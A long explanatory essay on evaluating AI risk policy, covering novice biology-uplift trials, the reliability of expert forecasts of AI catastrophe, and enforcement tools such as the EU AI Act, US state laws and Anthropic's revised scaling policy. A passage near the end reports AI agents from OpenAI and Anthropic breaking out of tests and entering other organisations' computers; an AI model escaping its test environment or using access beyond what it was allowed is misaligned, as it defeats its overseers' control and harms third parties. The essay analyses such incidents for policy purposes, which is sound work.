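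In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data) from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by about two and a half. Because so few people finished, a few different outcomes could have reversed the result. If two more people had finished with AI and two fewer without it, the counts would have been 6 and 3, and AI would have appeared to double a novice's chances.

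Hong and colleagues had planned for many more completions. Their calculations assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Biology experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 12% and 27%. At the success rate that the internet group actually reached, the trial had a power of about 36% to detect a doubling of the odds. It would have missed an effect of that size almost two times in three. A standard approximation gives the number of people that each group needs:

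n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups, and the constants are for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks of the trial in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. They emphasise that effects above 2.6 are unlikely. This offers little reassurance to an official who worries about a doubling, because both a doubling and no effect lie well inside the interval. The absolute numbers are more reassuring, because very few novices finished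 even with AI. The models of mid-2025 evidently did not turn beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks.

### Newer models and more skilled people

The result was already becoming outdated before the trial ended. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to one of the trial's senior authors in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year. He proposes running such trials about twice a year, on several models at once, to check the faster tests that developers use between trials.

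A reanalysis gives a specific reason to expect more from later models. Only 12 people in the AI group assembled the right DNA molecules. The obstacle seemed to be a lack of practical skill, because 56 of the 60 who requested materials had apparently requested the right ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found from laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts that many of these people had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate in the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 12 in 29 (41%), compared with the 12 in 56 (21%) implied by the earlier figures.

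The 41% is probably an overestimate, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been better with their hands. Still, choosing the pieces is a purely computational task, and the models often gave bad advice on it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift, though only a laboratory trial can confirm this.

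AI helps novices a great deal when they work entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two studies measure different things, since a person can answer questions about cell culture correctly and still fail to keep cells alive.

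Gupta and colleagues had people with a little scientific training plan attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group used a search engine and another used an AI model. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts rated the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study confirmed a material increase only for radiological weapons, even though the model sometimes gave expert-quality instructions in other fields. No group revised its plans without the model. People often improve a plan when they return to it the next day, so the estimate for revised plans includes that improvement as well as the effect of AI.

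Reflection concedes that the results of its planning trial are not statistically significant and that the trial does not capture laboratory skill or access to materials. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. None of these studies tested a 2026 model or a trained biologist in a laboratory. Trained people may well benefit more, because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but warns that these will be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define in new research than in a known procedure.

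### The harm that a rule prevents

Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk would leave a government ignorant of how much harm a particular rule prevents. Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose attackers would succeed with biological weapons ten times a century without AI and fourteen times with it, so that AI adds four attacks. A licensing rule cuts off half of the attackers who depend on AI, but half of those find an unlicensed model. Then

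harm prevented = marginal risk × share cut off × share who find no substitute = 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

Now suppose the government instead makes sellers of genetic material check their customers, and the checks stop half of all attacks.

| Situation | Successful attacks per century | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | |
| AI, no rule | 14 | 0 |
| AI, with licensing | 13 | 1 |
| AI, with checks on sales | 7 | 7 |

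A rule that restricts only AI can at most remove the risk that AI adds. Checks that apply to everyone also stop attackers who never used AI, so a government could have good reason to require them even if trials showed that AI adds almost no risk. Conversely, AI might add a great deal of risk that no licence can remove, for example once a developer has published a model's parameters.

None of the trials described so far compared results with and without a rule. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) comes closer, because it examines how safeguards change a biology assistant's answers and how much they hinder legitimate users. But it uses benchmark scores, which it describes as proxies rather than measured reductions in biological risk. Its results do not confirm that the safeguards block access selectively, sparing legitimate users.

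Researchers could measure a safeguard's effect on people by adding a third group to a trial like the one in Cambridge. This group would use the same AI models with the filters switched on, and the difference between its results and those of the unfiltered group would be an estimate of what the filters prevent. METR says extra models are cheap to include because most of the costs are fixed once the participants are there. The low completion rate would still be a problem, and the organisers would again need hundreds of people in each group.

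Such a trial would still measure the effect of the filter rather than of a law requiring it. If the large developers would install filters anyway, the law prevents harm only where a developer would have left them out or later removed them. To estimate the law's effect, officials also need to know what companies would have done without it, which they cannot learn from a laboratory trial.

### Harms that have never occurred

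No government can count catastrophes that have not happened, and a run of quiet years is weak evidence that its policy works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year and a law halves it to 1%. The probability of ten quiet years is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 without the law, and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 with it

A quiet decade is thus almost as likely without the law. By the approximation used for the trial, researchers would need about 1,800 years of observation with the law and another 1,800 without it, even if they could combine years from many countries and treat each country as independent, so they have to study events that happen more often.

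Precursor events are smaller incidents that share a cause with the catastrophe. Aviation authorities collect reports of near-collisions for this reason. With AI, a government might count suspicious orders for genetic material, or accounts that developers closed because the user sought help with a pathogen. These counts depend on how hard people look. A law that requires developers to report incidents may raise the number of reports even as incidents become rarer, and a company that stops looking will report fewer incidents even if just as many occur. A rule can also reduce the small incidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe, if it deters careless amateurs but not groups that plan patiently.

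Intermediate steps provide more data than final outcomes. Hong and colleagues divided the laboratory tasks into stages and found that a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 stages they monitored. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, which fell just short of statistical significance, and the AI group got there about six days sooner. If an attack requires k steps, its chance of success is

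P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the probability that someone who has passed all the earlier steps also passes this one. A measure that halves any one of these probabilities halves P, provided that the attacker cannot go around the step and the others stay as they were.

Multiplying average effects across tasks is risky because AI does not help equally with every task, and because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the next. If AI raised success by a factor of 1.42 on each of three tasks, multiplying would give a factor of about 2.9 for the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues' fitted model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

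The trial also left out the steps before and after the laboratory work, such as buying materials and releasing the virus. Researchers have so far relied on judgement rather than experiments to estimate how greater laboratory skill would affect the likelihood of an outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high.

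Comparison across jurisdictions is the only one of these methods that examines laws directly. The usual calculation subtracts one change from another:

effect = (after − before, with the law) − (after − before, without the law)

If incidents fall by five in a state that passed a law and by three in a state that did not, the law's estimated effect is a reduction of two. This assumes that both states would have followed the same trend without the law. But legislatures often act after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

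Frontier models create a further difficulty, because a developer may sell the same model everywhere. If it tests the model for longer to satisfy one state's law, customers in every other state get the safer model too. Incidents then fall equally in states with and without the law, so comparing them shows no effect even though the law worked. Local measures such as checks on sales avoid this problem, but attackers can move. If a law drives two attacks across the border, attacks fall by two in the state with the law and rise by two in the neighboring state. The comparison then suggests that the law prevented four attacks when it prevented none.

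## Whether probabilities of catastrophe can guide policy

When nobody can count a harm, officials can still ask experts how likely it is. Many experts have given a number for human extinction caused by AI, and the number has an obvious use:

expected deaths = probability × number of deaths

With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. Most people would call both chances small, but the first could justify far more drastic laws than the second. A government that bases policy on expected deaths needs an estimate of the probability that is at least roughly right.

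Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no existing estimate is reliable enough to guide policy. They accept these forecasts as research and as a possible aid to private decisions, but they hold governments to a higher standard because governments can force people to comply. If a government restricts the open release of AI models, for instance, it owes an explanation to the companies and users who lose out. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A probability given without justification does not meet this standard. For example, if someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, anyone would ask for the evidence.

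### Past cases, theories and personal judgement

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by citing past cases, offering a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for forecasts of extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but with cars the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the eurozone, no country had ever left. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that one could still class an exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction from AI, the reference classes people have tried include animal extinctions,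 the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps a forecaster with the main questions, which are whether developers will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No human has seen an asteroid impact cause a global catastrophe, yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of that risk. Such estimates work because the system is purely physical. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can calculate, partly from data on nuclear weapons tests, what size of impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The chance of a catastrophe is then the chance of an impact above that size.

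The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has an accepted model of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many operations as a human brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions were right, they would have no bearing on whether people would lose control of the result. Nor does it help much to break the catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities, because someone still has to guess each one. If one person gives each of five steps a probability of 0.5 and another gives each 0.8, their totals differ by a factor of ten:

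0.5⁵ ≈ 3%, and 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

That leaves personal judgement. The most careful attempt to collect it, in Narayanan and Kapoor's opinion, was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They could earn money by persuading one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

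| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the experts' 75th-percentile estimate is at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th-percentile estimate. This compares the high end of one group's estimates with the low end of the other's. The medians differ by a factor of eight, which is still a large difference when calculating expected deaths. A follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

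Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side of the tournament materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They find this hard to explain if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, and easier to explain if they were looking for support for what they already believed. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, where events could soon have proved them wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI system might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

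The answers also depend on who takes part and how organisers ask the question. Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common. They also pointed to a survey of the public in which estimates of the probability of extinction were six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the tournament's participants were probably less easily swayed because they had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities, though nobody in the discussion could say how much less.

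Larger surveys have a similar problem. The organisation AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey on the future of AI. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk view for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others declined for the same reason, those who answered were more worried than the profession as a whole.

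### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasters who cannot justify an estimate can rely on their track record instead. Someone who has called many elections correctly does not become credible when he predicts an alien landing, and nobody can wait until 2100 to score a forecast. They also make a statistical argument about overestimates of rare events.

Forecasting sites score a prediction by comparing it with what happened. Two common scores are

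logarithmic score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Brier score = (probability given to the event − x)², where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not

Better forecasts earn a higher logarithmic score and a lower Brier score. Suppose that forecasters F and G each predict a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F reports it, while G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a chance of one in a million. F is the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that F scores better.

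Call G's lowest forecast ε, here 0.01. F and G behave differently only on a share ε of events. On those, F's average advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score, so over all events it is of order ε² or ε³. The luck in an average of N scores shrinks only as 1/√N, and F's advantage shows once the luck is smaller than that. N must therefore be of order

1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ for the logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² for the Brier score

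This is about a hundred million forecasts in the first case and about a trillion in the second. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates the probability of rare events.

The conclusion is too strong, because much of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different events. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them and most of the luck would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, or roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. A simpler check is to collect a set of unrelated events, such as 300, that a forecaster put at 1% each. If none happens, his estimates were probably too high, since correct estimates would give this result only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of the time.

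Such a test is possible for rare events in general if the organisers can find hundreds whose outcomes will soon be known, but the tournament had only 172 questions across all subjects. The test would also show skill only with the kinds of rare events on the list, so it would still leave open whether a forecaster's skill extends to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score discourages very low estimates, because someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster who thinks the chance is equally likely to be one in a million or 2% does best to report the mean, about 1%. But a government that trusted the forecaster would need this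 mean to calculate expected deaths, so from its point of view reporting it is hardly a distortion.

### Two replies

Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the paper by Karger and colleagues and later worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends forecasts as statements of belief for which people can be held to account. She argues that everyone in the debate makes claims about the future, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Numbers make the claims comparable, and a series of them shows how opinion responds to news. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. Their forecast was 45% by 28 January and reached 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article denying that Russia would invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

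Hickman also wants forecasters to state in advance what would change their minds. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and would raise it to one in a thousand after a cyberattack that used AI and shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a probability of 1%. These figures do not fit together, because the route through the attack alone already contributes

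0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

which is ten times the sceptic's total. The slip is Hickman's own, but it supports her case rather well. Had she written "very unlikely" and "more worried", nobody could have found it.

The comparison with Ukraine helps Hickman less. Russia invaded within weeks, and everyone could then see who had been right. Someone who gives extinction a 3% chance by 2100 faces no such test, because he also expects humanity to survive. Hickman proposes following forecasters on shorter-term questions about AI and distrusting those who are repeatedly surprised by progress. This holds them to account for their forecasts of progress, but it does not provide the explanation that a government owes to people whose freedom it restricts. Better discussion of warning signs might help officials find one.

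*In partial defence of p(doom)* makes a more modest case for "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. It treats the number as a way to start a conversation about reasons. If a Nobel laureate gives a high figure, people will ask him why, and the figure doesn't have to be well calibrated for that. An official who accepts this argument should base the law on the laureate's reasons, which he could have given without the number. Giving a number can also end a conversation early. Experts were bewildered when Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate was only 15%.

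The other reply is that unreliable estimates may just as easily be too low as too high. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, they could be confident that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and even likely to increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why these policies should not also have to do some good if the risk is high.

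Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find these reasons less persuasive and leave them out because they think those who call for restrictions must justify them. This is a defensible rule about coercion, though the people whom a dangerous model might kill have not agreed to the risk either. But a burden of proof only settles what to do when the evidence is poor, and doesn't show that the risk is low. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk is also a prediction about an unprecedented situation, so it needs evidence as much as any forecast of extinction does.

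The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability. Their argument still limits what officials can infer. Officials cannot treat an estimate of 3% as a measurement, or the lack of a measurement as a reason to assume 0%. They can still ask whether a policy would be worthwhile across the whole range of estimates, which depends on its costs.

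### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is far more than has ever happened through AI but well short of extinction. The experts gave separate answers for a world of slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and a world of rapid progress, where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Their median estimates of a catastrophe caused by AI were:

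| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The survey's participants also estimated the chance of a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% among the public. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. Officials can check this forecast within a reasonable time. Participants mostly expected such events to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and governments can look for precursors in both areas.

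The same researchers have found that their participants tend to underestimate how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 tournament questions with known outcomes. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

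Later surveys show the same tendency. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader objected that the set contained only 15 problems and that earlier models had together already solved three.

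The other example, which does not depend on this small set, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its survey, open from 20 April to 11 May, asked about the longest software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

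These errors affect one part of a forecast of catastrophe. Let w be the probability of rapid progress, and suppose for simplicity that slow progress is the only alternative. The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is then

w × 10% + (1 − w) × 2%

An expert who thinks w is 25% arrives at 4%. If he learns that he has underestimated AI and raises w to 50%, he arrives at 6%. But he cannot learn from any mathematics or programming test whether the 10% and the 2% are right.

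The tournament offers little help in deciding whose estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of any long-term risk. This is weak evidence, since the groups of participants differed little in accuracy and many questions concerned things that rarely change. The experts came closer than the superforecasters on AI progress and also worried more, which could be a reason to trust them more, but they were further off on green technology. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may expect rapid change in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI. The next group of questions will have answers in 2030.

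AI systems may soon produce many of these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are now about as accurate as superforecasters on its test. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast* because the test compares new models with answers that humans gave in 2024. In either case, a record on questions with known answers leaves as much doubt about an AI system's forecasts of extinction as about a person's.

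### Which action would lower the probability

An official could not choose a policy from a probability of catastrophe alone, even a perfectly reliable one. In a reader comment on the essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Malcolm Sharpe observed that policymaking needs a causal estimate of what an intervention would do. With asteroids, scientists can estimate the danger assuming nobody intervenes, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. If they included the mission in the first estimate, the danger might look close to zero, and someone could wrongly conclude that the mission was unnecessary.

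Sharpe doubts that AI has a comparable baseline. Without human activity there would be no AI and no risk, and the developers who build AI systems make them more controllable as part of ordinary product development, because customers want products that do what they ask. A forecaster who gives a 3% chance of catastrophe has therefore assumed something about how careful companies and governments will be, usually without saying what. Two forecasters might both give 3%, one because he thinks the danger is small and the other because he expects strict laws to contain a large danger. They would give opposite advice on whether to pass those laws.

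Sharpe goes too far in thinking this makes probabilities useless for AI. An official doesn't need a world without any precautions as his baseline, because he can compare the risk with and without a particular law, as he would compare numbers of accidents. If the risk is 10% and no available law changes it, the reduction is zero. If the risk is 0.5% and a law halves it, the reduction is 0.25 percentage points, or 20 million expected deaths if the catastrophe is extinction, so the lower probability is the better reason to legislate. Kayyem, who spoke about disaster management at the Harvard Kennedy School, applies the same standard to emergencies. If a disaster kills 4,000 people when it could have killed 100,000, she measures success by the difference.

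The 2026 survey comes closer than a single probability does to estimating what a government would gain by slowing AI down, because it separates rapid from slow progress. But the fivefold difference by 2100 is not such an estimate. A world in which progress is slow because the research proved difficult may differ in many ways from one in which a law slowed it. If a law slowed progress, for example, developers might move to another country or work in secret.

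Forecasters could estimate a law's effect directly if they were given a description of it and asked for the probability of catastrophe with and without it. Researchers tried something similar with Covid-19 policies, in a study that rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method worked as well as ordinary scoring, though they doubt that it would for extinction. The estimates would be more useful for smaller harms, such as cybercrime losses, because officials could later compare them with what happened. But to give any estimate, forecasters would have to judge whether companies would obey the law and whether an agency could detect violations.

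## Legal and administrative means that work reliably

Whether companies obey a law, and whether an agency notices when they don't, depends on much more than the wording of the law. A speed limit slows nobody down by itself. A legislature has to authorise it, a sign has to show a number, a camera has to record the cars, someone has to read the pictures, a court has to be able to fine the driver, and drivers have to mind the fine enough to brake. A lever on AI developers needs the same six links:

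1. legal authority that the courts will uphold and the next government will not withdraw;
2. a defined target, so that a company knows whether the rule applies to it and what it must do;
3. information about the target, from the company or from somebody else;
4. staff who can judge that information;
5. a sanction that the company would rather avoid;
6. a change in conduct that moves the variable.

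Like the attacker in Chin's model, a government using a lever has to complete every step. Suppose each link holds with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The whole lever then works only about half the time:

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

If five links are that good and the sixth holds one time in ten, the result is

0.9⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.06

A legislature that responded by doubling the fine would probably be strengthening a link that was already sound.

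Several American measures have failed because they lacked a secure legal basis, a problem that better inspectors would not have solved. The Institute for Law & AI reports that federal courts blocked laws against election deepfakes in Hawaii and California, reasoning that such broad laws could deter parody and satire. The Biden administration introduced reporting on large computing clusters and identity checks on cloud customers through an executive order, which the Trump administration repealed.

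### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has the most complete legal means now in force. Its AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's 2024 AI Act, but it could not enforce their duties until 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can since then evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*), so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

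The office normally starts with a request for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the request must include its legal basis and purpose, a deadline, and a warning that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can bring a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

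By December 2026, the Commission was known to have formally used these powers only to request information. It sent the first requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions about security and about twenty companies received questions about copyright and training data.

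OpenAI and Anthropic then received further questions because their AI agents had broken out of tests during the summer and entered other organisations' computers. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the companies had received questions.

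The third link, information, has already caused problems. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies do send reports, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, adds that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May. Fines may fix failures to report. But Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and a reporting duty can't make a company share information it doesn't have.

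Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in dealings with the AI Office, notes that the office has opened one channel for complaints, another for whistleblowers and a third for companies that build products on somebody else's model. An employee who knows about an unreported incident can therefore tell the office about it.

Someone still has to assess the information developers send. The AI Office has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, considers this far too few. Virkkunen concedes that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate, and that evaluation takes talent, expertise and time. Her office sent developers guidance on external evaluation along with its questions. It has also appointed a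 lead scientific adviser, and the European Commission, in its *Call for participants*, invites experts to advise on "embedded" evaluations of the riskiest models.

Without enough qualified staff, the office has to rely heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and test results independently. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, but on this point the letter agrees with Virkkunen's own account of how hard evaluation has become.

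### When a fine changes a company's decision

Wilson's view that punishment must above all be certain applies to companies at least as well as to burglars, since companies employ people to do the arithmetic. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so that the maximum fine is €600 million, and that a month of extra safety work would cost it €100 million in lost sales. If p is the probability that the Commission detects a violation and imposes the maximum, the developer saves money by complying only if

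p × €600 million > €100 million, so p > 1/6

If the probability of being fined is 5%, the expected fine is €30 million, and a company that cared only about money would skip the work. The Commission could change this by raising the probability to 20%, without increasing the fine. It would need better information and more staff, so weakness at the third and fourth links also weakens the fifth.

Real companies also worry about their reputation, and a ban on sales could cost them far more than a fine. But a ban applies to a particular model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can respond to a restriction by reporting that it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He thinks regulators should pay more attention to preventing the next incident, for instance by cutting models off from the internet until the developer has solved the safety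 problem.

Fines also come late. The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes measures that prevent harm, such as licences and testing before release, from those that respond to it, such as incident reports. Responding to harm lets a government learn from what went wrong without having to predict every danger of a technology with so many uses. This approach suits harms that people can repair. For a catastrophe, the threat of punishment helps only if it deters people beforehand, because no fine based on turnover could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

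### State laws and the White House Accord

In the United States, the states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, signed in September and December 2025, impose largely similar duties. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents. Developers that don't comply face civil penalties. Both laws identify these developers partly by training compute. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the two laws are starting to work as a national standard in practice.

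California's SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in October 2026. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For the developer in the example above, a fine of that size, even if it were certain, would be about 1% of the cost of the delay. The law therefore has to influence such a company mainly through publicity and the risk of repeated violations.

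Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These could strengthen the information link, because someone outside the company's management would examine its records. They suit procedures better than models, because developers replace models so quickly that a model's successor will often be on sale by the time the audit takes place. The auditor can still check whether the company follows its own rules from one release to the next.

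At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit), but no court can enforce it. The companies may well do everything they promised. If one of them doesn't, an auditor might notice and even publish the fact, but the accord gives the government no penalty to impose.

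### What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has changed such a promise. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing more dangerous models, included a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that if Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors, it would no longer pause under the new version.

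The company's main reason was that a pause by one developer may not make anyone safer. If careful developers stop while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful ones set the pace, and those who stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also argued that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that some of the strongest safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve alone. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits it to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

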